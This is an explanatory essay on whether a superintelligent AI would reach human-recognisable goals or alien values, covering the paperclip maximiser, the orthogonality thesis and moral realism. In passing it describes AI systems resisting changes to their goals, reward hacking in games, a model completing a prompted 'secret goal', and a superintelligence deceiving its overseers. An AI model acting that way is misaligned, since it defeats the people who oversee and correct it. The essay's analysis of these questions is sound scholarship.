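# Whether a highly capable AI would converge on goals humans recognise or settle into alien values

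## What is being asked, and in what terms?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a machine far more intelligent than any person would want. Some expect it to arrive at goals that people recognise, either because intelligence brings moral insight or because the machine would have learned from people. Others think that intelligence puts hardly any limit on goals, so the machine might devote itself to something no human would see the point of. A smaller group suspects that it would run out of reasons to do anything. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly outperforms humans in almost every cognitive domain. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because chess is all it can do. People might find it very hard to stop or correct a superintelligence, so its goals would matter a great deal.

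### The paperclip maximiser

The stock example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a single, arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined this happening because a well-meaning team of programmers made a bad mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice towards people, who are simply in the way or useful as material.

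*Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, explains that the example uses paperclips because people are very unlikely to choose that goal and it stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

Suppose, though, that the machine existed and kept growing more capable. It might come to find paperclips worthless and adopt goals that people recognise, such as understanding the universe or looking after others. It might stick with paperclips, or drift to something stranger, and so hold *alien values*, meaning final goals whose point a well-informed human could not see. Or it might stop pursuing goals at all. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) mentions in passing that a superintelligent AI might lack motivation altogether. The sea squirt is a small biological precedent for a creature that gives up thinking once it has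 what it needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom (2012) tells that story in *The Superintelligent Will*, but also gives a reason to doubt that a modest goal would bring a machine to rest. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there were 32, as long as the checks used up nothing it cared about.

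### Goals, utility and intelligence

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. The paperclip maximiser has paperclips as its final goal and wants steel and electricity only as means. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a community site about reasoning and AI, the machine even improves its own intelligence as a means of making more paperclips. The dispute is about final goals. Any human would understand why a machine guards its power supply, but an observer who saw only that subgoal would learn very little about the machine's final goal.

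Decision theory offers a compact way to write goals down. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To find the *expected utility* of a plan, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A rational agent, on this theory, picks the plan with the highest total. Take a maximiser whose utility is simply the number of paperclips, choosing between a proven factory and an experimental one that has a 30 per cent chance of working:

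- Proven factory: 1.0 × 1,000 = 1,000
- Experimental factory: 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 1,500

The agent gambles on the experimental factory. If its utility function is changed so that any output of 1,000 or more counts as 1 and anything below that as 0, the proven factory scores 1.0, the experimental one scores 0.3, and the agent chooses the proven one. Its knowledge of factories is the same in both cases. The probabilities come from its beliefs about the world and the utilities from its goal, and the calculation has no step in which more accurate beliefs could correct the goal.

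Real agents may not fit this scheme well. Müller and Cannon point out that the theory is about how a rational agent ought to choose, and people often choose otherwise. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might have no top goal, whereas his paperclip maximiser has one by definition.

The word "intelligence" causes more trouble, because writers use it in two senses. In 2012 Bostrom used it to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In that sense, a machine that efficiently converts a planet into paperclips is very intelligent. In the wider sense, intelligence also includes the ability to judge ends. Müller and Cannon give the example of an army, in which a foot soldier has to find good ways of carrying out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem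 is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their other example, an adult playing chess against a small child may see that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival shifts from one sense to the other. Häggström (2021) disputes this.

Part of the disagreement over the paperclip maximiser is therefore about the meaning of "superintelligence". If the word implies an ability to judge ends, then a machine that never examines its devotion to paperclips is not a superintelligence. (Bostrom's 2003 definition includes "general wisdom" among the things at which a superintelligence excels, which is hard to reconcile with the paperclip example.) Whichever definition is used, it is still a factual question whether a machine could be enormously skilled at reaching its ends and have no tendency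 to revise them. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, implies that it could. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls this separation unrealistic, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Whether this argument also applies to machines, which have a different history, is an open question. There are further disputes about whether moral truths exist for a superintelligence to discover, and whether discovering them would move it to act.

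The narrow sense is old. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reason discovers what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to do either. Hume thought a desire could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that in fact tastes bad, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement, and the desire itself is neither true nor false. He therefore held that reason does not forbid a man to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Bostrom's example, some 260 years later, is much the same,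 with paperclips in place of the finger.

### What counts as a recognisable goal

"Human-like values" can mean several things. An AI might have goals that humans share, such as relieving pain, or goals that humans understand but reject, such as revenge or rule over everybody else. It might also have goals whose point no human could see even after a full explanation, and only these count as alien values. An alien goal can still be easy to state, such as making as many paperclips as possible, which a child can understand without seeing any reason to want it.

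Values can also be alien because they give familiar concerns strange weights. Hume's man has an ordinary dislike of being scratched, but nobody can understand how much weight he gives it. Bostrom borrows a subtler case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He always chooses great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday, and he could plan his life around this preference flawlessly. A machine might likewise come to care about everything people care about but weigh it in a way that made no sense to any of them, so a list of the things an AI values would not settle whether its values are human.

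Recognisable goals can still be dangerous. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) expect that if their account of present AI assistants is right, dangerous behaviour in those systems will come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. People know these motives from history and novels. An AI driven by them would have goals that humans understand and reject, and it might do as much damage as a paperclip maximiser.

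### Could, probably would, must

The claim that a highly capable AI *could* have alien values requires only a coherent example, and the paperclip maximiser is meant to be one. In a footnote, Bostrom limits his thesis to this kind of possibility. The thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but it leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

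The claim that such an AI *probably would* have alien values needs a different kind of support, namely evidence about how people build these systems and which goals tend to result. Bostrom makes such a claim in the same paper, where he says that a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is plausible if the designers have to write the goal down, since human values would take far longer to specify than sand-counting. It is much less obvious for a machine that learns from what people have written.

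Other claims are about what must or cannot happen, for example that any sufficiently intelligent being must become good, or that no machine could ever care about anything human. A single possible counterexample refutes either claim. A hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips therefore counts against the first claim, but nearly every AI that people build could still turn out decent.

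Writers easily confuse claims of these different strengths. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) carefully states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that being very good at reasoning from ends to means "doesn't guarantee" that a system will have any particular final goal, human welfare included. This claim does not predict which goals the system will have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap in a related argument, that AI systems will endanger humanity by seeking power. That argument needs a strong version of the claim that agents with different goals share certain subgoals, and the paper contends that the leading defences fail to establish a version strong enough.

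### From possible minds to trained ones

The idea that an AI could have alien values owes much of its intuitive appeal to Bostrom's 2012 description of a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the British television comedian, seem to us about as different as two people can be, but we are comparing them only with other humans. With their brains side by side, an observer might be unable to tell which was whose.

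An extraterrestrial would be less like us than another human is, though perhaps more like us than one might expect. Because it would have evolved, it might well care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and if it came from a social species, it might resent cheats. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. People tend to overlook this possibility because they project their own responses onto other minds. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monster from another world carrying off a woman in a torn dress, which wrongly implies that a giant insect would find the same things attractive as the human artist.

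The picture shows how large the space of possible minds is, but it can't be used to work out odds, because nobody picks minds from that space at random. Where a real system falls depends on how its developers make it. The method now in use differs a good deal from the one Bostrom assumed in 2003, in which designers would specify a machine's original motivations.

Today's AI assistants run on large language models, which developers train in stages. In *pretraining*, they show a neural network text, mostly written by humans, and repeatedly adjust it to better predict what comes next. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the quantity at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, or word-sized pieces, from books, web pages, archives and computer code. Marks and colleagues observe that, to predict how a worked solution to 347 × 28 continues, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To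 continue a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he is seeking the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues documents. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in prediction on a smaller set of dialogues where an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly follows. In its simplest form, described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), people rank different answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that the reward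 model gives its answers higher scores. The score is the *reward*, the numerical signal that reinforcement learning trains a system to increase. One variant skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, and another replaces the human judges with an AI system. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that there is little transparency about the process.

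No one writes a final goal into the machine at any point in this process. Training strengthens some dispositions and weakens others, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether the result amounts to a final goal, and which one. The human text used in pretraining also has effects that later stages do not remove. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading openly available reward models and found that their biases varied with the base model they were built on. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words about agency, roughly getting things done, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about communion, or getting along with others. The difference persisted even when the preference data and the fine-tuning were identical.

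Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. In one of their examples, researchers started a reply for the model Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had rewarded such a goal, and think it more likely that the model drew on the many stories about AI in its training text. If so, the model took the most famous alien goal in the literature from human culture.

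They are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, raises a further concern. Because models learn to simulate human-like characters in pretraining, longer and more intensive post-training might make them less like those characters. Post-training already increased substantially during 2025, and Anthropic expects it to keep increasing.

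## Can any level of intelligence go with any final goal?

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so an agent's position on one axis doesn't restrict its position on the other.

He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, or the processing power to connect that goal to its decisions, and without that connection it would hardly count as having the goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), went further and called the thesis false if taken literally. For example, an agent that needed twenty years to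 check what its goal was could not function, and an agent that wanted to impress people who admire inefficiency would have a reason to become less capable. Armstrong therefore defended a restricted thesis, which excludes cripplingly complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It still covers goals such as making paperclips, counting sand and feeding the hungry, so the exceptions weaken the original thesis very little.

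### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

If Hume was right that reason alone never moves anyone to act, then no discovery could by itself give a machine a new goal. Many philosophers think he was wrong, however, and Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on the answer. He described three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever those beliefs motivate it to do. A paperclip maximiser could feel some reluctance to hurt people and go ahead anyway.
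- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of that kind.
- A very capable system might have nothing inside it that works like a human belief or desire. A theory about beliefs and desires would not apply to it, and its builders might still be able to direct it at any goal they liked.

Any one of these is enough to save the thesis, because the thesis is only about what is possible.

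Bostrom used Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays to make a related point. Parfit thought such a preference irrational, and Bostrom was willing to grant that, as long as it did not count as unintelligent. His thesis is about intelligence in the narrow sense, so he can agree with a critic who says that no fully rational being would care only about paperclips. He made the same reply about moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a machine might lack whatever faculty full understanding takes. He used the narrow sense because a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality can still be powerful enough to change the world.

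### One planner, two goals

Suppose a planning system has a stock of steel and three ways to use it. It predicts these results:

| Plan | Paperclips | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Large factory | 10 million | 0 |
| Large hospital | 0 | 4,000 |
| Small factory and small hospital | 6 million | 3,000 |

If the planner's utility is the number of paperclips, it ranks the large factory first, the mixed plan second and the large hospital last. If its utility is the number of patients treated, it ranks them in the reverse order, though the predictions are the same.

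A cleverer version of the paperclip planner studies some old maps and works out that the large factory has an even chance of being flooded before it makes anything. The expected output of that plan falls to 0.5 × 10 million + 0.5 × 0 = 5 million, so the planner switches to the mixed plan, which treats about 3,000 patients as a side effect. Better prediction has changed what the planner does, but its only goal is still to make paperclips.

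The example assumes that knowledge and goals are separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticises classical decision theory for the same assumption. Armstrong partly agreed. He thought the thesis was trivially true for an AI built like this planner, but neural networks and human beings do not have a utility function that an engineer can remove and replace. He took on the harder task of defending the thesis for agents like these too.

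### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong begins with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and discards those that do not fit what it has seen so far. It weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, so that simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining programs. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. But the method is the same whatever the reward is for, so Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true at this extreme.

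A commenter on Armstrong's earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, pointed out that AIXI maximises a signal it receives through its senses, which is different from caring about the world outside. An AIXI rewarded for each paperclip would pursue the reward rather than the paperclips. The published paper therefore refers to reward signals where the draft referred to utility functions. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky accepts that a computable relative of AIXI has the same limit, and he thinks nobody could easily adapt it to care about creating diamonds. He does not regard this as a problem for the thesis, because the thesis requires only that some design can have the goal.

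Armstrong extends the argument to agents that could physically exist by imagining an AIXI-like being that is given some goal G and asked to design the most effective G-pursuing machine our universe permits. Although the being itself is impossible, the machine it designed would be possible. The argument assumes that the best such machine would be highly intelligent, which a critic would deny. Armstrong relies more on how much the critic has to believe. If no effective agent could have goal G, then a human society would fail to design one even with a million years, vast resources and a credible threat of destruction for failing. A rich society that badly wanted G would also be unable to pursue it effectively itself.

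If people can build human-level AI at all, he thinks it reasonable that they could give it any goal some human has had, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers and self-cannibals. For stranger goals, he points out that someone with a gun to their head will push buttons or put sharks into tanks without becoming less intelligent. Engineers could reproduce this threat inside one machine, using a simple module that measures progress towards the goal G and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there is none.

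Armstrong defines goals by behaviour alone, so an agent that ends up making ice cream from very different starting points has ice cream among its goals. By this definition the whole machine has goal G, even if the threatened part of it wants only to survive. The case is less clear if a final goal has to be something the agent wants for its own sake, though Armstrong expects that a human-like subsystem would soon adopt G as its own, much as hostages sometimes take their captors' side.

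Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence. The process used to create a superintelligence, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, might be unable to produce one with certain kinds of goal. He calls this possibility "incompleteness" and finds it more plausible than "convergence", the claim that every superintelligence of human design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He argues that anyone who wants a particular goal achieved has a reason to stop the AI from drifting away from it. A designer with immoral aims would use every available trick to make the machine indifferent to morality, and convergence requires all such attempts to fail, including those by designers who foresee the drift. He also questions why failed attempts would lead to similar goals, since bugs and bad luck would more naturally produce a wider range of them.

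His other main argument concerns an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If an Oracle is connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI can think of possible actions, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and take the one that serves G best. The pair amounts to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must also think Oracles are impossible. Yet every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of actions in order to plan, and it would be strange if engineers could never use that skill for a different goal. The argument requires the Oracle to answer honestly. Armstrong similarly concedes that a committee of human-level AIs checking a superintelligence's actions would fail if the superintelligence could trick any group of human-level minds.

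A commenter on the draft challenged the case against convergence more directly. Suppose that beyond some point an AI can improve itself only if it has "philosophical ability", meaning skill with confusing problems that nobody can state formally. Suppose also that this ability leads every mind that has it to the same goal. Then all AIs past that point would share that goal. Armstrong replied that people know too little about philosophical reasoning to rule this out or to call it likely, and that he meant only to show that convergence is very unlikely. The commenter thought "very unlikely" was too strong, which seems right given how little Armstrong said people know about such reasoning.

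### Possible, easy or likely

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that somewhere among all possible designs there is an agent that pursues the goal. For the strong form, he imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty in working out how to make paperclips, and they would remember to harvest food in the meantime. The strong form is that an agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could be at least as good at making them, with no twist or defect in its mind. "The agent is as tractable as the goal," as he puts it, where a tractable problem is one that a mind can solve with a feasible amount of computation. If no payment could help anyone achieve a goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, the thesis does not cover it. (Armstrong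 is more generous and counts even logically impossible goals, since an agent can set out to disprove a basic rule of logic.)

The strong form of the thesis could turn out to be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot would make it less capable than someone making paperclips for money. Or it might have special trouble ensuring that its later versions still wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky sees no hint of either problem in the mathematical work on self-modifying agents, although by early 2017 the agents in that work still needed impractically large amounts of computing time. He also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals would survive reflection in a powerful AI, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them, in which case the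 failure of the thesis could be bad for humans.

The claims that go by the name of orthogonality differ a good deal in strength:

| Version | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility (Bostrom; Yudkowsky's weak form) | Nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal has at least one possible agent | Proof that a broad class of ordinary goals rules out high intelligence |
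| Possible to build (Armstrong) | People who could build a superintelligence could give it nearly any goal | A goal that every method of construction fails to produce |
| Strong form (Yudkowsky) | Wanting something adds no difficulty beyond working out how to get it | A goal that makes its owner less capable than someone paid to pursue it |
| Likely in practice | Intelligence gives little or no clue to the goals of the AIs that people actually build | Evidence that training or developers' choices push capable AIs towards similar goals |

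Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worried that the thesis can be read as true but useless or as useful but implausible, and that people may switch between the readings without noticing. Armstrong's wording makes this easy to do. For AIs that people could build, he defends only what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on final goals. He probably means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A reader could just as easily take him to mean that knowing how intelligent a machine is should hardly affect one's guess about what it wants, a much stronger claim that his arguments do not support.

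The convergence Armstrong argues against is also extreme, since it covers every superintelligence that people could design. Even if Oracles are possible, overseers can control a superintelligence, and a determined villain could build a villainous one, nine out of ten superintelligences might still have similar goals because most developers wanted similar things and used similar methods. Armstrong's point about designers who resist convergence has some force against a strong tendency towards similar goals, but only if that tendency goes against the designers' wishes, since they would otherwise have no reason to resist it.

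Armstrong did not claim to show which goals are likely. He wrote that a specific team would build the first AIs by specific methods, probably aiming for a narrow range of goals, and that the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning not to count on intelligence to produce good goals. In the draft, he also predicted that by the time the first AIs were about to be built, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed", because people would know enough about the methods to expect particular goals, either the intended ones or specific mistakes. The published paper omits this passage, but the prediction was sensible. Now that developers have settled on pretraining and post-training, the details of those methods are a better guide to what an AI will want than the thesis alone.

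### Values that shift without converging

The strong form and convergence may both be wrong. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that values tend to change as an agent becomes more intelligent, but that they do not all become the same. On the graph, goals that did not depend on intelligence would be orthogonal to it, and goals that converged to a single point as intelligence increased would be "diagonal", a term Taylor takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Taylor expects real minds to have "oblique" parts that do neither.

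Some of the argument is about consistency. Imagine a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Anyone could charge this trader a penny for each of three swaps and leave them with the fruit they started with. A highly intelligent agent would tend to lose preferences like these, whereas a simple agent cannot do enough computation to be consistent about everything. Intelligence and preferences therefore cannot vary independently. This is a good argument, but it affects the form of an agent's goals more than their content, since an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can be perfectly consistent. Taylor accepts that the standard theory of rational choice leaves the utility function open, and uses this to argue against full convergence.

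Taylor also doubts that an agent's beliefs and values are cleanly separable. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a utility, so one can raise the first, lower the second and leave every choice as it was. Take an agent that thinks rain and sun equally likely. An umbrella is worth 6 to it in the rain and nothing in the sun, while going without one is worth 4 in the sun and nothing in the rain:

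- Umbrella: 1/2 × 6 = 3
- No umbrella: 1/2 × 4 = 2

Another agent puts the probability of rain at 2/3 but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain:

- Umbrella: 2/3 × 3 = 2
- No umbrella: 1/3 × 4 = 4/3

Both agents take the umbrella. The second agent's total for every option is two-thirds of the first agent's, so nobody could tell the two apart by their choices. If beliefs change with intelligence, and different mixtures of belief and value can explain the same behaviour, it is hard to be sure that values stay fixed. The obvious reply is that beliefs about the weather respond to evidence, while a liking for staying dry may not. Taylor, who calls this one of the weaker arguments, doubts that real minds divide neatly into beliefs and values, and points out that reflection and language can change what people value and how they act.

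Yudkowsky's story about aliens has a version of this problem. It replaces a strange desire for paperclips themselves with ordinary desires and a strange belief about who will pay for paperclips. As a mind grew more intelligent, it would revise such beliefs, including its view of which aliens were honest and what they would accept as a paperclip.

A goal is more directly at risk when it depends on a mistaken picture of the world. One of Geraschenko's test cases is a powerful agent that wants as much phlogiston as possible. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released phlogiston, but it does not exist, so it is unclear what the agent would do once it learned this. Taylor suspects that paperclips raise a similar problem, because the category is most natural to minds of roughly human intelligence. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new picture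 of the world, but a good one would change Taylor's mind on this argument.

Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from diagonal, which would be close to full convergence, but admits it is unclear what question this is an answer to. Wei Dai observed in a comment that the practical consequences may be small. As long as superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values would suit us, which ones they get matters as much as ever.

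*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) builds on Taylor's essay by adding competition. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but doubts that one would last. As its understanding of physics improved, the machine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms, and it might lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. Those rivals would be no kinder to people. The essay doesn't estimate the size of this burden, so it is hard to know whether it would matter. Yudkowsky holds that a paperclip maximiser can do science for as long as science leads to more paperclips, and so need not fall behind more curious rivals. A commenter also questioned whether competition favours intelligence, given how well ants do. The essay concedes that a single machine with a silly goal might win early and shut out its competitors, which would seriously weaken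 its argument.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

Most of this reasoning doesn't depend on how real AI systems work, but the philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, looks for support in current methods. He challenges critics of the thesis to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Reinforcement learning seems to be evidence that it need not. Engineers choose the reward, and a system can learn to excel at earning almost any reward, including a very simple one. In Dung's view, the reward corresponds to the final goal and skill at earning it corresponds to intelligence, so the two are independent.

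When designers carelessly specify the score in a video game, an AI system often finds an exploit to collect points without playing as they intended, for instance by going round in circles indefinitely. The system may be superhumanly good at the game, but its skill does not make it pursue the goal the designers had in mind.

Dung admits that the reward must not be too sparse. A system rewarded only for proving a famous unsolved theorem would probably never earn a reward, and so would have nothing to learn from. Dung also admits that the real-world tasks a superintelligence could handle are far more varied than those in a video game, and leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could teach all the abilities they require. A reward for making paperclips in a simulated factory would be unlikely to teach a machine law or chemistry. Training broad enough to teach both might limit which rewards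 engineers could use, and so which goals the machine could end up with.

Dung also treats the reward as the system's goal. He uses an undemanding notion of a goal, in which attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. Under a more demanding notion, a system might acquire as its goal something that merely tended to accompany the reward during training. Dung is unsure how far his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, since some philosophers deny that a system trained only by supervised learning can have goals at all. He counts commercial language models as support for his view because their training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. But a model has already learned a great deal from predicting human text before that stage begins, and his argument does not show that abilities learned this way are equally independent of goals.

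## Would a superintelligence find out what is right and act on it?

Dung's argument from reinforcement learning is about goals that engineers choose to reward. Moral truth might be a source of goals that engineers do not control. If understanding what is right were enough to make a mind want to do it, even a paperclip maximiser might eventually stop. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, includes moral realism among four challenges to the usual account of what a superintelligent machine would want. As Dung reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

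1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. People can know these truths, and a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it. This is moral internalism.
4. A superintelligence would therefore have some motivation to act morally, and so would act morally.

Häggström himself calls the challenges "far from conclusive". The conclusion is about every possible superintelligence, so a single possible exception would refute it.

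A popular, nontechnical version of the argument starts with Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would surely give up his indifference if he thought clearly, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how much an operation hurts. In the same way, the argument goes, a mind far cleverer than any human would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would have mastered calculus and logic, and it would be odd if morality were the one abstract subject it failed to understand. One can easily imagine a brilliant being that rejects the theory of evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to do so.

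Dung also mentions a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception, and most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. Many of those who left were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had urgent reasons to oppose the regime regardless of their intelligence. Knowledge can also improve people's behaviour without giving them new final goals. A child who learns how much stealing upsets the victim may stop stealing, but only if he already minds upsetting people.

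### Are there moral truths to find?

If moral realism is false, a superintelligence has no mind-independent moral truth to discover. People could still care a great deal about surviving, but a machine that ignored their wishes would not be making a factual mistake.

The philosopher Sharon Street made a well-known argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants than parents who did not, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct. Darwin remarked that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

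Street asks how natural selection's influence on our moral beliefs is related to the moral truths that realists believe in. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed our beliefs towards the truth. A realist might answer that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that certain values led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, which could be so whether or not there are any moral truths. Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it.

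Realists often reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which they can use to correct the feelings evolution produced. People have discovered a great deal about prime numbers, even though understanding them did not help our ancestors have more children. The comparison has some force, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs and nearly always end up agreeing, whereas moral reasoning relies heavily on convictions about particular cases. Street gives us reason to doubt those convictions.

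David Enoch, another philosopher, gives a different reply, which assumes that survival is generally good. Evolution inclined our ancestors to value whatever helped them survive, so their values would roughly match the moral truth even though nobody had detected it. The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes one moral truth to explain how people could know other moral truths. His explanation also relies on our evolutionary history, so a machine could get roughly correct values this way only by learning from people.

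A moral realist can also give up confidence in human morality. On this view, moral truths exist but many of our beliefs about them are wrong, and a machine that learned its moral views from human writing would learn the errors too. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that debunking arguments like Street's make the problem of giving AI the right values harder to state and even harder to solve.

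### Could a machine find them?

A superintelligence might lack experiences that people rely on when they think about morality. Most of us learned that pain is bad by being in pain. A machine that felt nothing could still learn that people scream, avoid injuries and pay for anaesthetics, and it could read descriptions of toothache. Whether it would then understand why toothache is bad, or only that people say it is, depends partly on what moral knowledge is. If moral truths can be worked out by reasoning alone, as in mathematics, the machine might not need feelings. If knowing that pain is bad requires some experience of pain, the machine might have to be conscious, or make itself conscious, to know it.

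A superintelligence would also lack clear feedback on its moral beliefs. When an engineer's theory of bridges is wrong, bridges fall down, but no comparable event shows that a theory of justice is wrong. A system could therefore become extremely good at prediction and planning without ever having to correct a moral mistake. It would probably be much better than people at noticing contradictions between moral beliefs. That would help, but it could remove every contradiction and still have many consistent moralities to choose from.

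A commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of orthogonality, points out that Bostrom needs to claim only that a highly intelligent system may lack true beliefs on the subjects where we would like it to have them. The second premise therefore needs more support than the observation that a superintelligence would know a lot.

Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people morally ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But he objects that it might not care about doing what is right.

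### Does judging an act right make anyone want to do it?

The third premise is a strong form of internalism. It holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Suppose a severely depressed woman says that she ought to visit a friend in hospital but feels no inclination to go. A strong internalist has to say either that she has some motivation she hasn't noticed or that her judgement isn't sincere.

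Many philosophers find this too strict and prefer *conditional internalism*, which requires the motivation only in people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. The depressed woman may not meet that condition, and a superintelligence may not either. It is unclear what "psychologically normal" would mean for a machine, and a system can be very good at choosing means to its ends without being rational in every sense philosophers care about.

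A stronger desire might also outweigh any motivation that comes with a moral judgement. Most people who think they ought to give more to charity have some desire to do so, but spend the money on something else. Bostrom argued that a strong enough desire for paperclips could override a machine's moral motivation in the same way. The original argument therefore needs both strong internalism and moral motives strong enough to outweigh competing desires.

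Dung grants strong internalism despite these difficulties, because he thinks the argument fails anyway. He considers *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to act on it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives sound ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists, who think that people can make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them, use amoralists as their standard argument against internalism.

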